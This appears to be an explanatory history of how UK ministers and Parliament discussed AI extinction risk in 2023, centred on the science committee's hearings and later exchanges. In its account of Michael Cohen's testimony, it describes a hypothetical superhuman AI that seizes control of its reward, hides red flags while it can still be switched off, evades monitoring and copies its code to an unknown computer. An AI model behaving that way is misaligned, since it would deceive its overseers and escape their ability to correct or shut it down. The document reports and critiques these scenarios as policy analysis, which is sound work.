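# Extinction risk from AI in the UK Parliament in 2023

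## How Parliament discusses a risk, and what ministers said about AI in 2023

In 2023 the British government began to describe artificial intelligence (AI) as a possible threat to human existence. The Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, discussed the idea with the heads of three AI companies in May, announced an international summit on AI safety in June and held it at Bletchley Park in November. Interest in AI had grown sharply since November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce and analyse language.

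Parliament discussed AI during the same months. It has two chambers, the House of Commons and the House of Lords. The public elects members of the Commons (MPs), while most members of the Lords (peers) are appointed. Some peers, called crossbenchers, belong to no party. Hansard, the official record of what members say, shows when each of them took up the idea that AI might end humanity, joked about it, or changed the subject.

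### The risks in question

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second kind matters for AI because, in one scenario that worries researchers, AI systems come to run the economy and the armed forces, nobody can take back control, and humans survive with no say in their future.

Extinction risk is the narrower risk that every human dies. In the usual AI example, a superhuman AI pursues a goal its makers did not intend and kills people because they stand in its way. Superhuman AI, also called superintelligence, is a system that does nearly every task better than people can. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large loss of life, or of a breakdown of society, that humanity would survive. For example, a terrorist group might use AI to design a virus that kills fifty million people.

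Present harms are those AI was already causing in 2023 or was about to cause, such as bias, fraud, surveillance and job loss. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, gave the Lords the example of an American soap dispenser that released soap only onto white hands (Hansard, 2022).

Official documents did not always distinguish between these outcomes. In the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), generally known as the White Paper, ministers wrote of "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence or AI biosecurity risks". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, so it need only match people, while superhuman AI outperforms them. A biosecurity disaster might kill a few thousand people or everyone. It is therefore worth checking which of these outcomes a minister or an MP meant by "existential"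 in 2023.

There are also far more kinds of present harm, so a member with six minutes to speak could easily fill the time with those. To prepare peers for a debate in July, the House of Lords Library (2023) shared a futurist's list of the fifteen biggest risks of AI. Bias came second, privacy third, and the danger that AGI might pose to humanity's future came last.

### Where members can speak, and to what effect

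Select committees do the slowest and most thorough work. Each is a cross-party group of MPs or peers that takes evidence and reports on a subject. The Commons Science and Technology Committee, renamed the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee during 2023 (the science committee), took up AI most fully that year. Its report *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023) describes the committee's task as examining "the expenditure, administration and policy" of the science department. The committee opened its inquiry on 20 October 2022, some weeks before ChatGPT appeared, and first questioned witnesses in public in January 2023.

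A committee can put experts' evidence on the public record and require the government to answer its report in writing, but it cannot make the government follow its recommendations. In December 2020, for example, a Lords committee asked for a new committee of Cabinet ministers to commission a five-year national AI strategy. Ministers replied two months later in a formal letter, the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They declined to set up the Cabinet committee but promised a strategy, as Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer who had led the Lords' work on AI, later told the House. The government published the strategy in September 2021.

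MPs who are neither ministers nor opposition spokespeople can apply for a backbench general debate in the Commons chamber. The motion usually states only that the House "has considered" a subject. Members can interrupt one another, and a minister has to attend the debate and reply at the end. The motion itself has no effect, so the minister's reply is what members can hope to get from the debate.

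The Lords have a close equivalent, the "take note" debate. On 24 July 2023 Lord Ravensdale, a crossbencher, moved that the House "takes note of the ongoing development of advanced artificial intelligence", along with its risks and ways to regulate it. Such a motion commits nobody to anything if peers agree to it. A minister replies to the debate, though the reply may have little substance. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, complained in May 2022 that the reply to his speech on military AI a week earlier had consisted entirely of an assurance that a strategy would appear by the summer.

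Oral questions are quicker. Ministers answer them in each chamber on fixed days, and a member who has asked the question on the order paper can follow it with another that the minister has not seen. A member can therefore make a minister say something about extinction on the record, though the answer may not be informative.

The government chooses the subject and day of a ministerial statement. Members may question the minister immediately after an oral statement, whereas a written statement is simply entered into the record. In a written statement on 19 September 2023, the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), ministers told the House of "enormous opportunities but also significant new risks" and confirmed the dates of the summit.

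None of these proceedings can change the law. Parliament needs a bill for that, and the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, had written in her foreword to the White Paper, "Initially, we do not intend to introduce new legislation." Members who wanted the government to take extinction seriously in 2023, or to stop talking about it, therefore had no government bill on AI regulation to amend and had to use questions, speeches and reports instead.

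### What ministers said, and when

The government's language about AI risk changed over about ten weeks in spring and early summer. One entry below, the warning of 30 May, came from outside government.

- 29 March: Ministers presented the White Paper to Parliament. It placed existential risks from AGI among "high impact but low probability" risks that a new central team would monitor.
- 24 May: Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Downing Street's account of the meeting, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), described risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats".
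- 30 May: The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published the extinction statement, a one-sentence warning that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. AI scientists and company heads signed it.
- 7 June: Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety. In the UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, officials gave its purpose as agreeing measures to evaluate and monitor "the most significant risks from AI".
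- 18 June: The government named Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, to chair its Foundation Model Taskforce, a new body with £100 million to start with.
- 1 and 2 November: Governments, companies and researchers met at the Bletchley summit to discuss frontier AI, the government's new term for the most capable general-purpose models.

The White Paper's mention of existential risk is easy to overrate. It appears in one sentence of a box on coordinating risk assessment, well into a long document, and is followed in the next paragraph by a statement that a pro-innovation approach means "tolerating a certain degree of risk". Donelan's foreword mentions physical harm, national security, mental health and fears about jobs, but nothing on the scale of extinction. Still, one researcher called the sentence encouraging in a response published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)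 at the University of Cambridge.

Eight weeks after that box appeared, officials wrote in the Downing Street readout that the prime minister and the chief executives had "discussed" existential threats. They did not record who raised the subject or give a new view of how likely such threats were, so "low probability" remained the government's only published estimate. The readout came six days before the extinction statement, so the statement cannot have been its source. All three chief executives did, however, sign the statement.

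By June journalists had noticed the shift too. The House of Lords Library cited a *Guardian* article in which Dan Milmo and Kiran Stacey described a "change of tone" among ministers, from talking mostly about AI's benefits to talking about its risks. That change was unfinished, as descriptions of the taskforce show. In its briefing for peers, the Library described the £100 million as money to build a British equivalent of ChatGPT for the health service and other uses. Downing Street had already said in May that the taskforce would work on approaches to AI safety, and on 7 July the science department referred to the taskforce's "critical work on AI safety and research".

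The White Paper was the only government announcement in the list that ministers formally laid before Parliament. They published the readout and the news of the summit on the government's website, and members who wanted to discuss either had to find their own opportunity to raise it.

### Before 2023

Parliament had considered superintelligence at some length once before, through the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which was appointed in June 2017 and chaired by Clement-Jones. The committee collected 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses. In *AI in the UK* (2018), it concluded that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". Its members wrote that they had discussed machines that far surpass human intelligence, but believed the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". Their chapter on risks covers legal liability,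 criminal misuse and autonomous weapons.

The committee had fairly little evidence for this. It cited one computer scientist, Michael Wooldridge, for its judgement that there had been "little to no progress" towards AGI. It also reported the complaint, citing two submissions, that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from more immediate problems. This was a fairly common view among AI researchers in 2018, and a defensible one. The day after the committee published its report, *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), a blog post from the London think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, objected that the committee had left out the danger from superintelligent machines. The committee also recommended that the government convene a global summit on AI, five years before Sunak did, but it wanted the summit to settle norms for the design and use of AI in general.

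Ministers moved a little further than Parliament in the years between. The UK Government published its *National AI Strategy* in September 2021 and, in a section on "AI risk, safety, and long-term development", promised to take seriously the long-term risk of AGI whose aims do not match those of humans. Peers had a chance to ask about that on 25 May 2022, in a "takes note" debate on AI policy that lasted an hour and three-quarters. Ten members spoke, several of them about the strategy, but nobody used the words "existential", "extinction" or "superintelligence".

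Browne came nearest when, arguing for a ban on weapons that choose their own targets, he said that after a move "from AI to AGI" such weapons could develop faster than humans could keep up with. He also quoted a retired general, Sir Richard Barrons, who had called AI "potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons". Lord Evans of Weardale, a crossbencher, mentioned "tales of the apocalypse" only as one of the two extremes the media swung between. Clement-Jones had opened by citing Gato, a new AI system that could perform 604 tasks, as a sign of how fast the field was moving. The idea of a general-purpose machine led only to a joke from Lord McNally, who said that 604 simultaneous functions was a perfect description of Clement-Jones. The minister, Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, answered Browne on the definition of autonomous weapons and on the coming defence strategy, but did not mention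 AGI.

### Leading, following and resisting

Parliament led if members raised the risk before ministers did and ministers answered them. It followed if members started using the language after ministers did, or cited ministers' advisers as their reason for using it. It resisted if members argued against the idea or steered the discussion back to present harms. Members who never discussed the subject fit none of these categories.

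The requirement of an answer is meant to exclude cases like Browne's. He spoke of AGI ten months before the White Paper, but the minister did not respond to the remark and no policy reflected it, so it probably shouldn't count as leading.

Dates settle some of the later cases. A member who warned of extinction before 29 March 2023 could not have taken the idea from the White Paper. One who did so in April or early May may have been asking ministers to act on a sentence in their own document, which is still a sort of pressure. After 24 May the order of events shows much less, and it is more useful to look at whom a member cited. A member who cited Hogarth was relying on the government's own appointee, while the extinction statement was available to ministers and members alike.

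That common source is the main weakness of the test. In March 2023 more than 1,000 AI experts, researchers and backers signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in building "giant" AI systems, and MPs, peers and ministers could all read about it in the same week. Speaking first is therefore some evidence of influence, but far from proof. Parliament's members, some 1,400 in all, also did not have to act together. One might press a minister on extinction while another, in the same debate, asked to hear about facial recognition instead.

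## January 2023: the science committee hears that AI "could kill everyone"

The science committee held its first public hearing on AI on 25 January 2023, nine weeks before ministers published the White Paper. Greg Clark, the Conservative MP in the chair, began by reading out three questions that ChatGPT had suggested for such an inquiry, about ethics and transparency, jobs, and how to balance innovation against harm. His clerks thought it highly likely that ChatGPT had taken the questions from the inquiry's terms of reference. But ChatGPT could not search the web at the time, so it is more likely that these were the questions most people were asking about AI.

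MPs had launched the inquiry to scrutinise the government's plans for regulation and to see that people used AI ethically, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs warned of AI arms race to the bottom*, a trade-press report of the hearing. Extinction was not among these aims, but it came up in the written evidence. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student there, had sent in a paper that used the words "catastrophic" and "existential risk", and the committee made them its first two witnesses. The transcript, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), shows the chair, Greg Clark, keeping to an agreed order of questioners. One of them, the Conservative Aaron Bell, asked about what he called the "slightly bleaker part" of their evidence. The MPs therefore chose to discuss in public an idea that the witnesses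 had raised.

The risk of extinction took 28 questions to come up. Graham Stringer, a Labour member, asked Osborne whether people should be frightened of AI. Osborne predicted rapid change and, in his next answer, listed harms: bias, loss of privacy, military use, social media feeds and churn in the job market. Clark asked Cohen about benefits, and Cohen said the economy might grow "unfathomably" if machines learned to imitate people very well.

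Then the Conservative Tracey Crouch asked whether anyone knew if or when "transformative AI" would be developed. Cohen preferred to talk about superhuman AI, which he expected to arrive eventually because investment would continue until it did. Crouch next asked about the risks that AI posed to its users and to people who encountered it in everyday life. Cohen answered that superhuman AI carried a different class of risk, "which is that it could kill everyone".

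### Cohen's argument

Developers train many AI systems by reward. The system tries things and gradually does more of whatever scores well. Cohen compared this with training a dog. A dog that gets treats for obeying learns to obey, but if it finds the treat cupboard it can help itself, and its owner loses control of the training. Someone who tried to train a bear in the woods this way would probably lose the bag of treats, because the bear is strong enough to take it.

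A weak AI system can earn its reward only by doing what its trainers ask. Cohen argued that a system much cleverer than people would be in the bear's position. It could gain power in the world and take control of its own feedback, and that "would actually be what its algorithm tells it to do". It would not have to malfunction or hate anyone to do this. Once it controlled the reward, it would use as much energy as it could to keep that control, leaving none for people.

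Cohen summarised this in a Future of Life Institute researcher profile, *Michael Cohen*, where he wrote that without "special design choices", such tampering would probably lead to "the extinction of biological life". At the hearing, he spent more time on that condition than on the threat. When Crouch said he had implied that the risk could not be mitigated, Cohen replied, "No, it can."

He proposed banning only one class of algorithms, "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world". An agent takes actions rather than only making predictions. Long-term planning means it chooses those actions for a payoff far in the future. A learned model of the world means it has learned for itself how the world responds to its actions, so it could find ways to get its reward that nobody had thought of. Systems that only predict would remain legal, as would systems that imitate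 people, because a good imitation of a person is no more likely to take over the world than that person is.

Cohen thought this wording would also let legislators avoid arguing over what counts as AI, a question Osborne had told Clark nobody would ever settle. Crouch asked how anyone could regulate a "black box", a system whose inner workings people cannot read. Cohen replied that regulators could instead examine the design of the algorithm that produced the system, a design its makers do understand.

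Cohen told the committee that neither testing a system before release nor switching it off if it misbehaves would be enough. A system behaves quite differently when it can take over the process that rewards it than when it cannot, so good test results are little evidence of what it would do with more power. A system smarter than people in every domain would presumably avoid raising "red flags" for as long as anyone could switch it off. Cohen said that if he were such a machine, his first step might be to get online and copy his code to a computer nobody knew about.

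### What the argument depends on

The first half of the argument is strong, and it should be familiar even to people with no interest in extinction. A few minutes earlier, Osborne had told the committee about a dog in Paris in 1908 that received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. Soon it was rescuing a child every other day, and it turned out to be pushing them in. Osborne told the story to explain bias, saying that AI meets "the goals that we say, not the goals that we want". Anyone who accepts that about a recruitment program has accepted Cohen's starting point. The point about testing is also good, because no laboratory can safely give a machine a real chance to seize power.

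The second half also assumes that someone builds a long-term planner of this kind and connects it to the world, and that the planner ends up pursuing the reward itself rather than the tasks that used to earn it. Cohen largely took the last assumption for granted in front of the MPs, though he, Osborne and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had defended it at length in a paper, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*.

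An AI would also have to defeat humanity. Cohen admitted that the difficult part to grasp was that artificial systems might become as good at "outfoxing us geopolitically" as they already were at games. He told Bell that nobody would want to play an AI at chess with their life at stake. But Osborne had already warned Clark against reading too much into games, where the rules are explicit, the player can usually see everything, and the system can learn from an enormous store of past matches. Geopolitics has none of those features. Cohen acknowledged the gap and said that AI was becoming more general, which was true, but becoming more general is far from being able to defeat every government on Earth.

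He covered the final step, from a machine in control to a world without people, in one sentence. A machine that had secured its reward might conceivably leave some humans alive but powerless, which would still be an existential catastrophe but would not kill everyone.

None of this refutes Cohen. He was describing what would happen if people built a certain kind of machine, and he gave no probability that they would. He saw a small chance of superhuman AI within five years and some chance that it would not come for another sixty. He cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Because nobody knew when superhuman AI would arrive, Cohen said, "conservatism" required preparing for it to come early.

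### Osborne's support

Osborne endorsed everything Cohen had said. His endorsement carries less weight than a stranger's might have, because the two men worked together and had written their evidence jointly.

He also added his own argument, that AI was an attempt to bottle whatever had allowed humans to change the face of the Earth, and that if it succeeded it would pose as much risk to people as people had posed to the dodo. This argument is easy to understand but rather hard to test. It doesn't depend on a theory about rewards, only on the claim that a more capable species is dangerous to a less capable one.

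Osborne's main worry was competition. Google had recently called back its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and had said publicly that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted when releasing AI tools, because of pressure from OpenAI. Osborne saw a second race between the United States and China. When Clark asked what he meant by an arms race, Osborne said he meant it literally, since AI can steer drones and read satellite images. He said companies had a similar incentive to be first with a system that might eliminate the competition, and that there would be cause to worry if such a system went on to eliminate "all human life". He wanted governments to rule out these races and gain time.

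He pointed to nuclear weapons as a model, saying countries had been "pretty good at regulating" their use for several decades. If countries came to see advanced AI as comparably dangerous, he said, perhaps they could agree on something similar. Cohen made the same point with a thought experiment in which a button on Mars is labelled "geopolitical dominance" but actually kills everyone. If every government knew that, none of them would race to Mars.

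Cohen's analogy of a button on Mars works only if everyone understands that pressing it would kill everyone. Google and OpenAI were racing because they did not believe that AI would do this, or believed that they could build it safely. A government that put the danger at one in a thousand might well join the race, particularly if it thought a rival already had. Cohen knew that a shared understanding had to come first, but he had no method for producing one beyond getting the world to listen to "many of the leading academics".

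Osborne was also careful about timing, though most of the later coverage ignored this. He expected that AI might match human beings this century and then far surpass them, but said of that prospect: "at least to my mind, it is not an immediate one". He said current systems were a long way off, and that ChatGPT could not work out how to join two pieces of paper using scissors and a sticking plaster. He was confident that AI would be unlikely to compete with people at leadership, negotiation or persuasion for at least the next five years.

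### How the members replied

Four MPs engaged with the extinction argument: Crouch, Bell, Stephen Metcalfe and Katherine Fletcher. All four belonged to the governing Conservative Party.

Crouch took the premise as given and asked how regulators could cope without an agreed definition of AI, and whether the regulator might itself be an AI. Cohen supposed that AI could help but thought humans could manage.

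Metcalfe co-chaired Parliament's informal cross-party group on AI, which he had started in 2016 because he worried that machines would take his constituents' jobs. He said that six or seven years later he had seen no such effect. He also doubted that AI could cause extinction. "Back to your 'Terminator' plot, surely we can just pull the plug?" he asked. Cohen had not mentioned *The Terminator*, a 1984 film in which machines try to wipe out humanity. When Cohen explained why pulling the plug might not work, Metcalfe called it "an unrealistic scenario" without saying why, asked to leave the "rabbit hole", and went back to whether a black box could at least give repeatable results.

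Bell offered the best objection of the morning. He compared the idea with the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN, the European physics laboratory, would accidentally end the universe. That fear had sounded scientific but proved unfounded, and he asked why this one should be different. Cohen replied that academics had stopped worrying about CERN after looking at it closely, but were still concerned about AI after doing the same. His answer was fair about some academics, but it implied an agreement that AI researchers had not reached. *The Times*, reporting on the hearing, cited a survey of 327 scientists who worked with AI, in which 36% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The question included catastrophes that humanity would survive. Still, physicists were never this divided over CERN, so Bell's comparison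 fails.

Bell then asked whether anything in nature would limit what AI could learn, whether global regulation was realistic when nobody had to obey it, and whether the slow progress of self-driving cars showed that people underestimate the complexity of the real world. Osborne agreed with the point about cars. By the end, Bell seemed to be taking the idea at least half seriously, and said that the moment "might sneak up on us".

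Fletcher, a biologist by training, asked whether regulators could keep an AI in check by making it aware that it depended on electricity and maintenance, as animals depend on food. Cohen said that a sufficiently advanced system would start to worry about its power supply without any prompting. He saw this as part of the danger, since it would give the system a reason to take control of that supply. Fletcher pressed him on whether regulation could make an AI know that it was "beholden to a higher master", and Cohen was less confident that anyone could write such a rule.

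Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, questioned the witnesses before Crouch did and asked about bias and policing. She raised the case of a black man in America who had spent a week in jail, accused of a robbery in a place he had never visited. Osborne called that sort of police use a "no-go area". Butler told him that she was "very worried and nervous about AI" because it pursues the wrong goals ruthlessly, a concern close to Cohen's, though she may not have realised it. She did not ask about extinction after Cohen had brought it up, and she returned to bias with the next panel. The two remaining members, Carol Monaghan of the Scottish National Party and Labour's Rebecca Long Bailey, asked Osborne and Cohen no questions.

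The next panel came from industry, and the subject soon faded. Fletcher apologised for getting "over-excited" and, "despite some of the apocalyptic things", asked Katherine Holden of the trade association techUK what excited her about AI. Metcalfe brought up the "dystopian future" again, this time as slavery to machines. He still did not "necessarily buy into" it, but he thought regulation should make sure it did not happen. Holden said regulators could prevent a dystopia by coordinating better, and gave live facial recognition as her example. Manish Patel, who ran a healthcare AI firm, came closer to the subject. He suggested light rules for systems that only make predictions and stricter ones for work towards "a more human-like intelligence", a distinction similar to Cohen's between prediction and planning.

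The members were stricter about economics. Nobody asked Cohen or Osborne to send anything, but when Holden said that AI could add 10% to British GDP by the end of 2030, Bell called it "quite a remarkable claim", asked what it was based on, and had Clark request the source in writing.

### What the newspapers made of it

The national press led with the warning that AI could kill everyone. *The Daily Telegraph*'s headline, which the American technology site Futurism repeated, was "Advanced AI 'could kill everyone', warn Oxford researchers". The Independent's *‘Superhuman AI’ could cause human extinction, MPs told* connected the testimony to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that destroys humanity to make paperclips. *The Daily Mail* saw "worrying parallels" with *The Matrix*, according to The Week's round-up of the coverage, *Call for regulation to stop AI ‘eliminating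 the whole human race’*.

Journalists tended to make the witnesses sound surer than they had been. Osborne had said that if countries came to see AI as comparable in danger to nuclear weapons, they might agree on comparable rules. The Independent and The Week both turned this into a flat statement, "AI is as comparable a danger as nuclear weapons". The Independent also attributed Cohen's line about outfoxing people geopolitically to Osborne. Gizmodo's *British doctoral student tells Parliament* made the opposite mistake, reporting that Cohen had proposed regulating AI like nuclear weapons. Cohen's actual proposal was narrower, to ban one class of algorithm and keep the rest. By the next day the story had spread abroad, and TRT World's *Researchers warn AI could one day 'kill everyone'* (2023) said that without nuclear-style regulation there would be nothing humans could do.

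Unlike the *Telegraph*, *Computer Weekly* left out the claim that AI could kill everyone. It led with Osborne's comments on Google and OpenAI, and gave plenty of space to jobs.

These reports hardly mentioned the MPs. *Oxford researchers warn about the dangers of AI*, in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, covered them better than most, reporting that Bell had "voiced some skepticism". None of the reports included Metcalfe's judgment that the scenario was unrealistic. Their readers would have learned that experts had warned Parliament about extinction, but very little about what MPs thought.

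### 22 February: the companies answer

The risk came up again four weeks after the first hearing, when the committee questioned Jen Gennai of Google, Hugh Milward of Microsoft and Adrian Joseph of BT, with Bell chairing in Clark's absence. According to the second transcript (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023), Metcalfe observed that science fiction has a habit of becoming fact and asked whether the witnesses were worried about where AI might lead. Milward said he was "pretty excited" and Joseph said he was "uncomfortably excited". Gennai was excited too, though she said that Google had hired her to worry.

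Metcalfe was unimpressed by these answers. He said he was asking about fifty years ahead. The witnesses had talked about keeping a human in the loop, but an AI might decide that "we are the problem" and remove people from the loop because they were hampering its task. He asked whether anybody was thinking about that. This was nearly the scenario he had refused to discuss in January. He may have changed his mind, or may have wanted to see whether the companies had an answer.

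Milward, Gennai and Joseph had little to offer in response. Milward recommended the example of Mary Warnock, the philosopher whose committee had drawn up lasting principles for research on human embryos. Gennai described "horizon scanning" and said that Google consulted futurists. Joseph wanted more international collaboration and clear safeguards.

Fletcher then put Cohen's argument to them more directly, using the example of an advanced planning system asked to solve climate change. The system works out that cows are a large part of the problem. In fifty years' time it might control the machinery that makes their feed, so it could quietly get rid of them, and nobody would notice because the decision would happen inside a black box. She asked whether regulators should treat such systems differently from other AI, and whether anyone would know how to turn one off.

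Milward said, "I do not know what a long-term planning algorithm is," and added that Microsoft was certainly not developing one. He thought Parliament should deal with the most common problems while keeping an eye on the most extreme, which Fletcher described as "low likelihood but high risk". Gennai said she did not share the concern, because humans set an AI system's objective, choose its data and monitor what it does.

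Gennai's point that humans set the objective does not answer Cohen's argument. He feared a machine that pursues the objective people gave it by means they did not foresee, not one that invents its own purposes. Monitoring is a better answer, but Cohen had said that a sufficiently clever system would evade it, and none of the three witnesses addressed that. Joseph did allow that Fletcher's example might belong in a category of "unacceptable risk", and said that regulators would need new skills to deal with it.

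The academics on the second panel, Dame Wendy Hall of Southampton and Sir Nigel Shadbolt of Oxford, had other priorities. When Bell asked whether the big technology companies were taking the risks seriously enough, Hall spent most of her answer arguing that Britain needed its own large language model. Shadbolt found it encouraging that the companies were "alert to the issues". Fletcher tried again, proposing ten commandments for AI, starting with "thou shalt not kill" and an order to report what goes on inside the black box. Hall called the idea "great", and Shadbolt compared it with the way medical ethics had developed new concepts such as brain death. Shadbolt later returned to Fletcher's "self-serving systems", but his examples were deepfakes and self-copying malware, both of which already existed.

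### The rest of the evidence

After February, the witnesses came from drug discovery, medicine, schools, the music business, the actors' union, copyright law and the police. On 24 May, the day Sunak met the heads of the three AI companies, the committee questioned the Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence.

Sir Patrick Vallance, until recently the government's chief scientific adviser, appeared before the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 3 May, at a hearing that was not part of its AI inquiry. The passages it later quoted from his evidence were about work. He expected AI to have an effect on jobs that "could be as big as the industrial revolution", and wanted ministers to identify the occupations at risk and plan how to retrain people. Judging by those passages, he belongs with the witnesses who spoke about present harms.

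The inquiry also published written evidence from about a hundred people and organisations. The contribution most relevant to extinction, besides Cohen and Osborne's, came from Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, and Richard Moulange, a doctoral student at Cambridge. They wrote that AI could threaten national or international security by helping someone develop new biological or chemical weapons, causing a conflict to escalate by accident, or undermining nuclear deterrence.

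In these scenarios, people do the harm, deliberately or by mistake, and AI makes it easier. The AI need not be superhuman or have a goal. Most of the scenarios would be catastrophic but not existential, although an engineered disease or a nuclear war could be both. This made the submission easier to accept for a member like Metcalfe, who could doubt the whole argument about the bear and still worry about a terrorist using an AI that is good at chemistry.

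CLTR's recommendations were also milder than Cohen's. In its own summary, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, CLTR asked for more expertise around the regulators, cooperation with other countries on shared risks, and for the government to "consider" that extreme risks might need regulation that cuts across sectors and anticipates problems. It did not call for a ban there. Researchers at Cambridge, several of them from CSER, also sent evidence, and the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee picked out their suggestion that Britain could act as "a bridge between different systems" of regulation. In August, the committee also returned to Cohen and Osborne when it included extinction in its list of challenges.

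### Did ministers respond?

No minister gave evidence to the inquiry between January and the end of May. UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, the official list of the inquiry's publications, contains no government reply before 16 November 2023, and no letter between the committee and the science secretary before that month. The government has no duty to answer a witness, so this was not improper. On 22 February, Joseph came closest to speaking for the government, since he and Hall both sat on the AI Council, which advised it. But he was speaking mainly for BT, and an adviser's remark about unacceptable risk does not commit a minister.

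There is no evidence that the hearing led the government to mention existential risks in the White Paper of 29 March, though it could have encouraged someone in the department to keep the sentence in. The White Paper called these risks "high impact but low probability", which resembles Fletcher's "low likelihood but high risk" five weeks earlier, but professional risk assessors use such phrases all the time. Hall had also told the committee in February that the White Paper was due within a month, so officials had presumably written most of it by then, and ministers had already promised in 2021 to take the long-term risk of AGI seriously.

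Cohen had asked for a ban on one class of algorithm, and for governments to prepare as though superhuman AI might come early. The White Paper did not adopt these proposals either, and ministers instead proposed a team to monitor the risk.

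## March to early July 2023: members question ministers as the official language changes

Ministers had mentioned existential risk in the White Paper on 29 March, so members could ask about it from the next day, but hardly any did. Nobody seems to have published a monthly count of how often members used "existential" or "extinction" about AI, so the evidence is a series of dated exchanges. This section divides them at 24 May, the date of Downing Street's readout on "existential threats".

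### Before the readout

Members can also send a department written questions, which a minister answers in writing, usually within a couple of weeks. In February, before the White Paper, an MP submitted a written question about the safety of "human-level machine learning systems". In his answer of 20 February, Paul Scully, a junior science minister, promised to monitor long-term risks as well as immediate ones, but said the government would focus on "real risks arising from the use of AI rather than the technology itself".

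That principle makes sense for most present harms. The damage a facial recognition system does, for example, depends a good deal on who uses it and for what. But the principle doesn't fit Michael Cohen's warning to the science committee well, because he thought one class of algorithm would be dangerous in anybody's hands.

On 30 March an MP asked the department to respond to the open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Scully replied on 17 April with several reasons to discount the letter. People had questioned whether some signatures were genuine, some researchers cited in the letter had apparently raised concerns, and it was not aimed specifically at the British government. He described the planned central risk team as "aligned with the calls to action" in the letter, but did not say whether he agreed with the pause.

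On 3 May, MPs put oral questions to the science department (Hansard, 2023). Chloe Smith had just started standing in for Michelle Donelan, who was on maternity leave. Tim Loughton, a Conservative, compared AI with genetic engineering, where Parliament debates the ethics, adapts the law and sets up oversight. He said AI potentially posed "the same level of moral dilemma", and named fraud, impersonation and "malign players such as the Chinese Government" as dangers (Hansard text in Street Guide's *Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, 2023). Smith agreed that many technologies could pose a risk "in the wrong hands", which was close to Scully's principle.

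Darren Jones, the Labour MP who chaired the business committee, asked Smith how she would protect elections from fake videos, images and audio. She cited existing electoral law and the central team. Another Labour MP, Kevin Brennan, wanted protection for musicians and writers. Greg Clark asked whether Britain should "seize the initiative" on international standards for AI, and Smith replied, "The short answer is yes."

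Clark asked for British leadership on standards in general five weeks before Sunak announced the summit. Although he had chaired the January hearing, he gave no sign of having extinction in mind.

The Press Association's report, LBC's *MPs raise concerns about AI ‘explosion’* (2023), included a line about experts who wanted a pause so that AI would not "pose a risk to humanity". The reporter had added this as background. None of the MPs had said it, though readers might have thought they had.

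On 9 May, a peer submitted a written question about the concerns of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later signed the extinction statement. The peer asked whether companies were introducing AI before anyone could fully assess the risks. Viscount Camrose, the science minister in the Lords, answered on 22 May. Most of his answer described the White Paper, but he also said that he and the science secretary had met Hinton that month to discuss "AI risks and opportunities".

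This meeting may be the best evidence in these exchanges of where ministers were getting their ideas. They were talking directly to a leading scientist, so they did not need a member of Parliament to pass on the warning. Camrose did not say whether extinction came up, or whether the meeting was before or after the peer's question.

Sunak's own public remarks were still fairly ordinary. He promised "guardrails" for AI on 18 May, as BT announced up to 55,000 job cuts. The threats mentioned in LBC's *‘Guardrails’ will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* (2023) were job losses and disinformation.

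### Jones's adjournment debate, 22 May

A day's sitting in the Commons normally ends with an adjournment debate, in which a backbencher raises a subject for up to half an hour and a minister replies. Jones led the debate on 22 May, two days before the readout, and began speaking at 9:10pm.

He sorted the risks of AI into three levels, according to the Hansard text in Street Guide's *National AI Strategy and UNESCO AI Ethics Framework* (2023). He rated using AI to search the internet or book a restaurant as low risk. He saw medium risks, which he called "disruptive", in systems that could do a student's homework or the work of a junior solicitor or a journalist. He put threats to national security and human rights at the highest level. His examples were facial recognition that wrongly identifies someone as a criminal, a language model that helps a terrorist build a bomb, new kinds of cyber-attack,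 and deepfakes (convincing fake video, pictures or audio) made to interfere with an election or to imitate a kidnapped child.

Jones also sorted machines into four types. The last was "self-aware" machines that match or exceed human abilities. "Thankfully, as far as I am aware, those machines do not exist today," he said, and he did not assign them a level of risk. Humanity would survive every danger he listed, including the terrorist's bomb. By tying superhuman ability to self-awareness, he also made it sound more remote than necessary. The machine Cohen had described in January needed only to plan well, not to be self-aware.

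Jones had written to ministers at the end of April, asking them to bring together the United States, Canada and, if possible, China on the "safe and secure testing of the most advanced AI". He doubted that existing international bodies could build the facilities for this. On the day he spoke, OpenAI had called for a new intergovernmental organisation to oversee high-risk AI, and Jones suggested basing it in Britain. He also said that relying on guidance from existing UK regulators was "not fit for purpose" and that most of them lacked the expertise.

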